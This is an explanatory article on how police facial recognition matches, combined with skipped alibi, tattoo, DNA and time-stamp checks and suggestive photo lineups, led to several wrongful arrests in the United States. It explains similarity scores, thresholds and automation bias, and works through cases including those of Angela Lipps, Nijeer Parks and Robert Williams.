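# How a facial recognition match becomes a wrongful arrest: skipped checks, weak photo lineups and over-trust in software

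## What does a police face search return, and what is supposed to happen next?

Facial recognition software measures how similar two photographs of faces are. Police use it mostly to identify strangers. When a camera records a theft or a stabbing and nobody recognises the person in the footage, an officer searches for the face in a database of people whose names the authorities already hold. Michigan's state police have worked this way since 2001, according to their public question-and-answer page, *Facial Recognition*. The UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database. Many searches have led to the right person, but some have led police to arrest an innocent one.

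The wrongful arrests discussed here began with searches run after a crime, which British police call retrospective facial recognition. Such a search usually produces a list of names, and the people on it are not present for an officer to ask who they are. In live scanning, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. If a face scores high enough, the system alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to stop the person. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 4.6 million faces scanned by live systems in England and Wales in 2024, compared with 252,798 retrospective searches. Nearly all of the passers-by scanned triggered no alert. Michigan's state police do not own live scanning technology.

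### From a video still to an arrest

When a shop's camera has recorded a thief, for example, an officer or technician picks the frame that shows the face best. The picture of the unknown person that police submit to the search is called the *probe image*. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual American procedure from court papers and a police chiefs' association's guidelines. Under those guidelines, someone decides whether the image is good enough before it is searched. The New Jersey Motor Vehicle Commission, the state's licensing agency, used to search its own photographs for the police. The forms in its *Request for Investigative Photo Scrub* include an "image rejection" report with a box to tick for poor quality.

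The software then searches the *gallery*, the database of known faces. Galleries hold mug shots, driving licence photographs or both. Britain's Police National Database has more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Merino and colleagues put one Michigan gallery at about 49 million images, including expired licences. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that search more than 70 billion images.

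To compare faces on that scale, the software converts each one into a template, which is a string of numbers. The research programs tested in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) use 512 numbers per face. The software compares the probe's template with the templates in the gallery and gives each pair a *similarity score*, which measures how alike the two faces are. The score is not the probability that both faces belong to the same person, so 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance. Michael King, a biometrics researcher who co-wrote several of the papers cited here, advised New Jersey's Supreme Court that the scores are "not tied to a statistical degree of confidence" in the usual sense and depend on the algorithm (Justice Fasciale, 2026, *State v. Tybear Miles*). The scales also differ between systems. POST describes systems that score from 0 to 1, while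 the product that Britain has chosen for its new national service has useful cut-off scores between about 3,000 and 4,000.

The software sorts the gallery by score and returns a *candidate list* of the faces most similar to the probe image, usually in rank order. Britain's measurement institute assumed lists of up to 200 faces when it tested the new national algorithm, though it noted that police may use shorter ones.

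The *reviewer*, an analyst or officer, then looks through the candidate list and decides whether any face on it is the person in the probe image. In Michigan's central unit, the reviewer has at least 40 hours of training, compares the two faces feature by feature, and may forward a single candidate once another trained examiner has checked the choice. Some searches in the state don't go through this unit, because approved local agencies can search the mug shots themselves. The Michigan State Police's *SNAP Acceptable Use Policy* warns that training in how to use the application does not make someone a trained facial examiner.

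A reviewer may also find no match, and Michigan has a standard "no lead" e-mail for this. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that only one of nine searches by Detroit's police produced a lead in 2025. Reviewers do make errors, and two biases can cause them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny, as when a reviewer takes the top-ranked face because the computer ranked it top. *Contextual bias* is the distortion of a judgment by irrelevant information, as when a candidate's criminal record affects a reviewer's judgment of whether two noses have the same shape.

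If the reviewer settles on a face, the detective receives a name. Police call this an *investigative lead*, information that justifies further inquiry but does not establish who committed a crime. The detective should then look for *independent evidence*, which links the person to the crime without relying on facial resemblance, such as phone location records, fingerprints at the scene or a bank card purchase. Such evidence can also clear the person.

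Often the detective turns to a witness instead. In a *photo lineup*, the witness tries to pick out the offender from a set of photographs, commonly six in the United States. One shows the suspect and the rest show *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent, so the police know that a witness who picks a filler is wrong. Argueta and colleagues describe how a witness's choice of the suspect may lead directly to an arrest. That choice is not independent evidence in the sense above, because it too is based on what a face looks like.

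Police in the United States need *probable cause*, a legal standard of justification, to make an arrest or get an arrest warrant. For a warrant, the detective sets out the evidence in a sworn statement and a judge decides whether it is enough.

### Why the list has faces on it even when the offender is not there

The operator of a search can usually adjust two settings, which the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes. One is the number of faces to return, and the other is a threshold, the lowest score at which a face may enter the list. With a high threshold, the list can come back empty. If there is no threshold and the operator asks for 50 faces, the software returns the 50 highest-scoring faces in the gallery, however low their scores are.

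Police tend to run investigative searches with no threshold or a very low one. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), from the American government's long-running test of these products, describes the threshold in investigative work as "effectively 0", with human reviewers expected to go through a possibly long list. King told the New Jersey court that police may set a low threshold to make sure the search returns a full list. In that case, two searches each returned ten "matches".

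Bhatta and colleagues point out that any probe image is guaranteed to produce a top-ranked face. If the offender has no photograph in the gallery, that face belongs to someone else. The police do not normally know beforehand whether the offender is in the gallery, and the list looks much the same either way. Even when the offender is on a list of 50 different people, the other 49 are not the person in the picture.

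There is a good reason for working like this, because a threshold that keeps strangers out also keeps some offenders out. Grother and colleagues used mug shots and a gallery of 12 million people, and set the threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for someone not in the gallery returned anybody. The two best algorithms then missed between 3 and 5 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, and the other leading products missed more than 8 per cent. Software has improved since 2021, but the trade-off remains, and Bhatta and colleagues add that no fixed threshold suits a gallery that keeps growing. A detective with an unsolved robbery would rather see too many faces than miss the right one, which makes sense as long as someone reliably rules out the wrong ones afterwards.

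A little arithmetic shows how the size of the gallery matters even when there is a threshold. The figures in this example are illustrative and describe no particular system. Let the gallery hold 250,000 people, one photograph each, and let the false match rate be 1 in 100,000: that is, when the software compares two different people, their score clears the threshold once in every 100,000 comparisons. Someone runs a search for an offender who is not in the gallery. The expected number of innocent people who clear the threshold is

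250,000 × 1/100,000 = 2.5.

One search makes a quarter of a million comparisons, so even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 yields two or three wrong people per search on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that no wrong person clears the threshold is about e^(−2.5), or 8 per cent, so roughly 92 searches in 100 would return at least one innocent person. The expected number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the gallery. At the same rate, searching 16.5 million photographs of different people would produce 165.

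With good photographs, good software produces far fewer false matches than 1 in 100,000 comparisons. Grother and colleagues derived a rate from the leading algorithms of 2021, which at a strict threshold returned a false match in about 1 of every 400 searches of 12 million mug shots. That is roughly one false match in 5 billion comparisons. At that rate, searches of the gallery of 250,000 would produce a false match only about once in 20,000 searches. The figure of 2.5 therefore does not predict how a modern system performs on a clean portrait. But investigators commonly search without the strict threshold and without a clean portrait, and the lower rate depends on both.

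A larger gallery also makes the wrong faces more convincing, because the software has more people to choose from and can find a closer lookalike. Argueta and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores of the best-matching strangers rose as galleries grew, while the scores of true matches hardly changed. They note that what matters is mainly the number of people in the offender's own demographic group, so doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has little effect on searches for women.

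### What a poor picture does to the ranking

Facial recognition can be nearly faultless with good pictures. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in a gallery of about 180,000, and the right person came first every time. Across a range of thresholds, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned nobody. However, the probe images were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory cautions that real probe images vary in quality and that the threshold may need adjusting accordingly. Merino and colleagues cite American forensic guidance that such systems work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and a face at the back of a shop may have far fewer.

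Blur in the probe image can push an innocent person to the top of the list. When the probe is sharp, the offender's own gallery photograph scores well above the best-matching stranger's. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that blurring or shrinking the probe image lowers the true-match scores. If the offender's score drops below the stranger's, the stranger is ranked first.

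Covering part of the face also lowers accuracy. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) added dark glasses to sharp portraits, and accuracy fell about as much as it did with strong blur or when the face was reduced to 37 by 37 pixels. The true-match scores changed much more than the strangers' scores. Glasses and blur together shifted the true-match scores roughly twice as far as either did alone. Sunglasses may be more deceptive than blur, because a sharp picture of a man wearing them looks like a good picture to the person who submits it.

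Even when the offender is not in the gallery, and so there is no correct match to miss, a poor probe image does harm because it gives both the software and the reviewer less detail for telling strangers apart. Bhatta and colleagues suspect that a wrong face often ranks first because of incidental similarities, such as expression, a beard or lighting.

### The rule: a lead, not proof

Police agencies' written rules reflect most of this. Michigan's state police require any e-mail that sends a lead to a detective to include a fixed warning that the lead is "not positive identification" and "not probable cause for an arrest", and that the investigation must continue. Their policy also forbids a photo lineup based on a lead alone. But the e-mail calls an independent investigation before a lineup "best practice", so a detective who reads only the e-mail could mistake the prohibition for advice.

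Dillon Reisman, a staff attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, quotes blunter wording from the state police's request form: "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST." The form also requires further investigation to confirm a possible match through other information or evidence.

In Britain the Home Office, the interior ministry, relies on two people. A specially trained operator looks at the faces that the search returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it for accuracy and weighs it with the rest of the evidence. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests states that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm." People do make the decisions, but when the investigating officer checks the operator's match by looking at the same two photographs, the police get a second opinion about a resemblance and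 still have no independent evidence. Michigan's peer review has the same limit.

Michigan's state police maintain that their tools never produce a false positive, because the agency sends out leads and never "positive matches". That is true only by definition, since a lead can still identify the wrong person. Whether that person is arrested depends on what the detective does next. The rules in Michigan, New Jersey and Britain all require more investigation at this point, but none specifies how much evidence is enough.

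## Which ordinary checks were skipped before the known wrongful arrests?

The rules let the detective decide how much more evidence a lead needs, so a wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest only if the detective doesn't discover the error. The Washington Post reported in *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police could probably have ruled out most of the people in the cases then known by doing basic checks before arresting them, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up DNA and fingerprints.

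The evidence about these cases varies in strength. Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon are suing the police, and much of what their lawyers have written is allegation, although police officials have conceded some of the facts. In Nijeer Parks's case, there are emails and a warrant application. The main source on Jason Vernau's arrest is a prosecutor's summary, with additions from his defence lawyer.

### Where the suspect was

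In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a program that searches billions of pictures scraped from the internet. As Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the search produced a "potential suspect with similar features" to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. West Fargo's police shared the result with Fargo's but charged nobody themselves because they did not think they had enough evidence.

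Fargo's police sent their case to the prosecutor on 2 June. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and a US Marshals task force arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was looking after a neighbour's children. Her lawyer, Eric Rice, said in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* that an officer looked at her social media, decided she was a good enough match and obtained the warrant. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, maintained that investigators had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", but Sottile could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the thefts.

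Lipps's Tennessee address could not clear her on its own, because she could have travelled, but it was a reason to check whether she was in North Dakota on the days in question. Her lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee. The defence told the prosecutor on 12 December that it had evidence in her favour, and eleven days later the detective, the prosecutor and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges.

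She was in jail for 163 days, a little over five months, from her arrest on 14 July to her release on 24 December. Some news reports say five months and others six. Fargo's assistant chief gives the 24 December release date, while a police timeline in Coen's *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (2026) gives 23 December, which was the day of the agreement to dismiss. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee and the last 55 in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

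It is less clear how much of that time Fargo's police were responsible for. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to Lipps's complaint, Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. Fargo's police say they can't tell whether the probation case or the extradition process kept her in Tennessee so long. The bank fraud charges therefore account for the 55 days in North Dakota and an unknown part of the 108 days before that.

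No Fargo detective interviewed Lipps until 19 December. Zibolski said his department first learned on 5 December that she was in custody, and that the county had no easy way to notify it. But NewsTalk 98.7 reported that the television station KVLY had obtained an email about the arrest that was sent to six detectives the day it happened. If they read it, they had five months to ask her where she had been.

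Zibolski's department first insisted it had used the right safeguards. In March 2026, he acknowledged errors. He apologised for any loss of public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The dismissal allows prosecutors to charge her again, and police have said they may. Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

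Alain Vizcay Osorio, a man in Kentucky, cleared himself of a cheque fraud charge in much the same way. Prosecutors dropped the charge after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to go ahead, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that the police did check where he had been and then disregarded what they found. Officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A search using surveillance images, which Dillon's lawyers describe as poor quality, led them to Dillon, a commercial crabber from the Fort Myers area, more than 300 miles away. According to his lawsuit, the result was "a 93% match". If that was a similarity score, it did not mean there was a 93% chance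 that Dillon was the man.

Dillon told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The police searched a database of licence plate readers, cameras that log passing cars, and found no record of his car anywhere near the restaurant. They also knew that the suspect was a "regular" there, which would be unlikely for someone who lives five hours away. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Dillon, and ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* alleges that the police left all of this out of the warrant application. None of these facts proves that he was innocent, since suspects lie and a plate reader only records the cars that pass it. But the police had all of them before the arrest, and each was a reason to look further.

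Reports disagree about his first name and the date of his arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023, while the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) calls him Robert. CBS News probably confused the arrest with the face search, which News From The States places in 2023, eight months before the arrest. That timing fits the August 2024 date in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*.

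After his arrest, deputies put Dillon in a group holding cell. The state attorney's office dropped the case within weeks, but it took about a year to clear the arrest from his record. Both the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff declined to comment for ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which oversees the search system, denied that it had failed to train officers and said it was "wrong" for the Jacksonville Beach officer to find probable cause solely from a photograph in the search results. Pinellas was a defendant at the time, so it had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere. Dillon filed his suit in June 2026, and the amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff.

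### What the suspect looked like

Height, build and tattoos offer a separate check on a face search because the software does not compare them, whereas looking at the two faces again adds little. If the person on the candidate list is much heavier than the person in the video, or has a tattoo where the offender has bare skin, the detective has reason to doubt the match.

Lipps alleges in her complaint that she would have failed this test because she differed from the woman on the bank's surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos. The city denies her allegations, and no court has yet compared the pictures.

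There was an unusually good reason to make the comparison, because West Fargo had searched using the photograph on the fake card, not the surveillance video. Zibolski himself pointed out that a person who carries a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph. He said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures as well. They also assumed that the card was the one used in Fargo's own case, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. When Fargo finally sent its surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre in March 2026, the centre identified other potential suspects.

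Lipps, however, alleges that Heck failed to disclose that the result came from the card, as Carmenaty reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest* (2026). If Zibolski is right about the mix-up, Heck could not have disclosed this because he did not know it. Lipps also alleges that both the state centre and West Fargo had flagged her in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the chief's account unless the centre had also searched the card. If it had, the second result would have looked like confirmation but added little, since both searches would have started from the same doubtful photograph.

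The ACLU of Georgia's list of wrongful arrests also includes Trevis Williams, whom New York City police arrested in April 2025. The list gives only his name and the place and date of the arrest, so it doesn't show whether his height or build should have cleared him.

### What the offender left behind

In 2019 a suspected shoplifter in Woodbridge, New Jersey, escaped from the police but left behind fingerprints on a glass door, a water bottle with his DNA on it, a Dunkin' Donuts receipt in an abandoned rental car, and one of his shoes. He also left a fake Tennessee driving licence, which the police pursued rather than the other evidence.

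According to Reisman's reconstruction from the case records, an officer photographed the licence with his phone and emailed the picture to Rockland County, New York. An investigator there cropped it, altered it "a little to get the pixels clear" and ran a face search, which returned a single possible match, Nijeer Parks. The Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" within half an hour.

The detective then applied for an arrest warrant. He told the judge that he had received a "high profile comparison" and had compared the licence photograph with a known picture of Parks, and that "it is the same person". Reisman notes that "high profile comparison" has no specific meaning. A judge could easily take it for a technical grade of certainty, when a program had only found a resemblance and a detective had agreed with it.

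When Parks heard that the police were looking for him, he went to the station to clear his name, and they jailed him for ten days. Reisman, who works for an organisation that wants a total ban on police face searches, writes that the police ignored Parks's alibi and the physical evidence. The Washington Post's reporting supports the claim about the physical evidence, citing documents from Parks's later lawsuit which show that the DNA and fingerprints clearly pointed to another potential suspect. The newspaper found no indication that anyone ever charged that man.

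Neither account gives the date the laboratory results came back, so the detective may not have known about the other man when he asked for the warrant. But he did know there were fingerprints and a bottle to test, and a shoplifting case is rarely so urgent that an arrest can't wait for the results.

Woodbridge paid Parks $300,000 in 2024 to settle his suit, without admitting wrongdoing. Its police did not respond to The Washington Post.

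### Whether the man in the video had done anything

Jason Vernau's arrest differs from the others because the software correctly identified the man in the image. In 2024 someone cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 at a Truist bank branch in Miami. Police ran a surveillance image through facial recognition and got Vernau's name. Vernau had been in the same branch that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and an investigator at the bank had sent police the wrong clip, according to a prosecutor's summary of the case.

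Any of several records would have revealed the mistake. Vernau's defence lawyer says the police never looked at his bank accounts or the time-stamp of the fraudulent transaction. The time-stamp was the simplest check, because it would have shown whether Vernau was the customer being served at that moment. When detectives questioned him, Vernau asked where his fingerprints and signature were on the cheque. He spent three days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

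A Miami police spokesman said the department had opened an internal investigation. Truist declined to discuss the matter. Six months after the arrest, Vernau was still trying to have the charges removed from his record.

More accurate software would not have helped Vernau, and it may not have helped others. In the Lipps and Parks cases, the probe image came from a forged document. A forger can put anybody's photograph on a card, and if the photograph is stolen, even a perfect search would lead to the person it was stolen from. So police need to establish that the face in the picture is the offender's before they try to identify it. They could have done this by checking the bank's transaction log in Vernau's case and by comparing the card with the video in Lipps's.

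### Would any bad tip have ended the same way?

These wrongful arrests could be blamed on poor detective work, and the software may hardly have mattered. On that view, officers who ignored fingerprints and didn't check a time-stamp would also have arrested the wrong person because of an anonymous phone call.

Vernau's case is the best evidence for this. An ordinary bad tip, a bank employee's mix-up, misled the police there, and they would have needed to check it however they had got the customer's name. Fargo's chief also blamed human failings. He told KFGO (2026) that he had found nothing malicious, and suggested "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that such mistakes are overwhelmingly "a technology and people problem".

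But carelessness doesn't explain how these particular people came under suspicion. A human tipster usually has some reason to name someone, such as being their neighbour or having seen something. Nobody in Fargo had any reason to think of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Without a search of billions of photographs, a careless detective might have arrested someone else or nobody, but would be very unlikely to have arrested her. The same is true of Dillon, who lived at the other end of Florida from the restaurant.

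A wrong answer from a face search is also harder to notice than most wrong tips. If an anonymous caller names the wrong man, the detective can often dismiss him at a glance because he looks nothing like the person in the video. The software returns people who do look like the person in the video, so a quick look tends to confirm the mistake. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who has litigated these cases, says in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that an error that comes with a similar face "taints the rest of the investigation". Even an officer who was wholly sceptical of the software could make the same mistake if he trusted his own eyes.

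Wessler, an advocate, also claims that police would do far more to corroborate an anonymous tip than they do with a face search. He offers no figures, but there are some signs of this in police files. The Washington Post found one report in which an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another stating that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. An officer probably wouldn't write that about an anonymous call. Not all of the investigators were habitually lazy, however. The St. Louis detective who pursued Christopher Gatlin studied the footage, visited homeless shelters and repeatedly telephoned the victim before trying a face search.

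Even so, no collection of cases like these can settle how much trust in the software contributed. A case report can show that police skipped a check, and sometimes that the check would have worked, as Lipps's bank records did once her lawyer produced them, but not why police skipped it. Heck may have trusted the match too much, misunderstood what West Fargo had sent him, or had too many other cases that week. Lawyers for the person arrested have reason to favour the first explanation, and the city has reason to favour the second.

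The known cases also overrepresent investigations in which checks were skipped. When a detective checks an alibi and rules out an innocent person, there is no arrest, no lawsuit and usually no newspaper story. The Washington Post observed that in every known case police had arrested someone without independently connecting the person to the crime, but that pattern is partly a result of how the cases come to light. To know whether face searches make detectives more careless, researchers would need to compare these investigations with others in which the same departments received a wrong name from a different source, and the known cases don't provide that comparison.

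The closest comparison is between two neighbouring police departments in North Dakota that had the same search result about the same woman. West Fargo's police treated it as too weak to charge anyone, while Fargo's sent a case to the prosecutor. Lipps alleges that West Fargo had a written policy that forbade arrests based solely on a match and limited the tool to trained officers. Fargo's police concede that they had no formal policy until 25 March 2026. This suggests the department's own practice mattered more than the software's output, but this is only one comparison, and the two departments were investigating different incidents and may have held different evidence. A written policy is also not enough by itself. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy much like West Fargo's when its detective had him arrested.

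## Why does a photo lineup fail to catch a wrong match?

When a policy tells detectives to investigate a face match further, many hold a photo lineup. In *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?*, Eyal Press (2023) reports Wessler's complaint that police often take such rules to mean merely "face recognition plus a photo lineup". In several of the known cases, someone looked at the photographs and confirmed the wrong person, even though a lineup seems like a reasonable check because the witness knows nothing about the software and can say no.

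### What a lineup tests

A lineup tests whether a witness recognizes the suspect as the offender. *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups* gives the core rule that a lineup must have one suspect and at least five fillers, and that the suspect must not stand out. A witness who remembers nothing and guesses among six photographs has a five-in-six chance of picking a filler. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers draw mistaken choices away from an innocent suspect, but that this protection disappears when the suspect stands out.

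Witnesses often pick the wrong person. In field studies covering 6,734 lineups, they picked a filler 24 per cent of the time, according to figures in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* by the psychologist Ryan Fitzgerald (2026).

Without fillers, which are photos of people known to be innocent, nobody can tell a mistaken choice from a correct one. In Nijeer Parks's case, an officer who had seen the shoplifter looked at the face search result and thought it matched his memory (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). The list of candidates that a face search returns has no fillers either. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) compares it to a lineup made up entirely of suspects, which earlier researchers had likened to "a multiple-choice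 test with no wrong answer".

How much an identification is worth depends on how likely the suspect was to be guilty beforehand, how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect and how often they pick an innocent one. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the police hold 1,000 lineups and the suspect is guilty in 30 per cent of them. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time. They will then pick 150 of the 300 guilty suspects and 35 of the 700 innocent ones, so the chance that a suspect they have picked is guilty is

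150 / (150 + 35) = 81 per cent.

The identification is strong evidence, raising the chance of guilt from 30 to 81 per cent, but witnesses have still picked out 35 innocent people.

A starting point of 30 per cent is close to an estimate from real police work. Wixted and Mickes, in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, discuss a 2016 study with the Houston police which estimated that 65 per cent of lineups contained an innocent suspect, leaving 35 per cent with a guilty one. Nobody knows for certain which suspects in real lineups are guilty, so researchers infer the share from how often witnesses choose suspects, fillers or nobody, and how confident they are. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects* reports that the method gave the right answer when researchers tried it on laboratory data in which exactly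 half the lineups had a guilty suspect. The Houston estimate is for lineups in general, and the share could be higher or lower among suspects who come from face searches.

### Choosing without having seen the crime

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and children for stealing watches from a shop. It was the first publicly known false arrest in which facial recognition played a prominent part. Jennifer Coulson, a Michigan State Police examiner, had run a search with a still from the shop's surveillance video and chosen an old driving licence photo of Williams, which the software had ranked ninth. She explained under oath that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks, according to The Washington Post.

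Detroit police then showed a six-person photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams. According to Press, the contractor had watched the surveillance video but had not been in the shop during the theft and had never seen Williams in person. The lineup could therefore test only the contractor's memory of the footage. Argueta and colleagues also note that Williams's lineup photo was an old licence picture, which did not show how he looked at the time of the theft.

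The police realised their mistake when Williams held a picture of the shoplifter next to his own face. He was larger than the thief, and his face was broader. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant based on a face match.

The software, the examiner and the contractor all relied on the same poor footage, so they did not independently confirm that Williams was the thief. If an image is too blurred to show that the thief's face is narrower than the suspect's, everyone who works from it will miss the difference. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone who has only seen the footage would pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time if he were the thief, and 80 per cent of the time if he merely looked like the thief on camera. If the chance of guilt was 30 per cent before the lineup, a pick raises it only to about 33 per cent.

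Other searches gave reason to doubt the match to Williams. A second algorithm returned 243 candidates, and he was not among them. A search of an FBI database returned nobody. According to Press, these results came to light only when Williams's lawyers obtained the records for his lawsuit. Argueta and colleagues say the list of 243 was the one that ranked Williams ninth, but Press's more detailed account says it came from the search that missed him.

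Adding fillers does not solve this problem, since the contractor's lineup already had five. Fillers could help when investigators identify someone from video. Yuen (2024) notes in *Face Matching Lineups* that investigators typically compare the footage with a single face, and she applies the filler method to that task. Adding known-innocent faces would expose a reviewer who says yes to almost anybody, but not a resemblance that the footage itself creates.

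Police in Maryland arrested Alonzo Sawyer after a similar confirmation from someone who had not seen the crime. On 26 March 2022, a man repeatedly punched a bus driver, LaDonna Wilson, outside Baltimore and stole her phone. An analyst ran a face search on a still from the surveillance footage and picked out Sawyer. Police emailed pictures of the attacker to Sawyer's probation officer, Arron Daugherty, who replied that the man looked like Sawyer but that he wasn't certain. After a detective visited and showed him the video, Daugherty signed a document identifying Sawyer. Sawyer said the two had met only twice and that he had worn a face mask both times.

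Sawyer's wife, Carronne Jones Sawyer, drove 90 miles to confront Daugherty and showed him more photographs of her husband. The next day, Daugherty emailed the detective that he had doubts. She told Press that Daugherty said the police had suggested the attacker was Sawyer while showing him the footage. The Washington Post states that the police pressured him. Daugherty declined to answer Press's questions, so the evidence of police influence is mainly her recollection of what he said.

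The police had also held a proper lineup, and its result was correct. The day after Sawyer's arrest, they showed six photographs to Wilson, who had been face to face with her attacker. She ticked "no" under Sawyer's picture and wrote, "Not the person who assaulted me." Sawyer's sister-in-law had already told officers that he was asleep on her couch at the time. He still stayed in jail until several days after Daugherty's email, and prosecutors dismissed the charges on 29 April. Argueta and colleagues include Sawyer in a list of wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup, but Wilson's form shows that she rejected him.

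Someone who did not see a crime can still provide useful evidence if they know the person in the picture well. Police eventually showed the same pictures to another man's mother, who recognised her son. He was in his early thirties and, at five feet eleven, seven inches shorter than Sawyer. She had known his face all his life, so she could add knowledge that was not in the footage. Daugherty had very little such knowledge to add, and the contractor in Detroit had none.

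### Steering the witness

Christopher Gatlin's case shows that police can get a wrong identification even from someone who was at the scene. Two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform near St. Louis. He suffered a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. The transit detective, Matthew Shute, eventually ran a blurry still of one attacker through facial recognition software, though a hood and surgical mask partly hid the man's face. The software searched more than 250,000 mug shots and returned several people, including Gatlin.

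Eight months after the attack, officers took a photo lineup of six men to Feldman's building. The Washington Post describes the recording from one officer's body camera. Feldman told the officers that he still remembered very little. Following their instructions, he discarded the photographs one at a time until he had two left, Gatlin's and that of a man with a notably lighter complexion. He then put Gatlin's on the discard pile, pointed to the other man and said, "I want to say it's him."

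The lineup had worked up to this point. Feldman had rejected the suspect and chosen someone else, presumably a filler, which fitted his warning that he didn't remember the attackers. But the detectives did not immediately accept his choice. A few moments later Feldman returned to Gatlin's photograph and said he wasn't sure which of the two it could have been.

Matthew Welle, a city detective, asked Feldman to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. Complexion was one difference between the two remaining men, so the question itself could work as a hint. Feldman thought the attacker might have worn a hat or a stocking cap, and Welle encouraged him to cover part of each photograph with his hands to picture each man wearing one. Feldman then picked Gatlin and looked at the detective expectantly. Welle said "Okay!" and told him to circle the photograph and sign his name.

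Feldman's statement was the only evidence the police had when they filed their complaint against Gatlin six days later. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. Months after his arrest, an officer mentioned the recording under questioning, although a police report had referred to it all along. Judge Brian May watched the recording at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used in court. He found that the detectives had pushed Feldman for a statement after he said he couldn't remember, and that Welle had suggested which photograph showed their suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

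Psychologists had long recommended safeguards against mistaken identifications. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) advised that the person running a lineup should not know who the suspect is, and that police should tell witnesses the offender may not be in it and record a witness's confidence immediately after an identification. The St. Louis detectives brought in a third officer to run the lineup impartially, but Welle, who knew which man was the suspect, stayed in the room and talked during the lineup.

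A review by the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that a witness's confidence is informative only at the first identification, before coaching and feedback can inflate it (Association for Psychological Science, *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*). In the first identification, Feldman hesitantly pointed at the other man.

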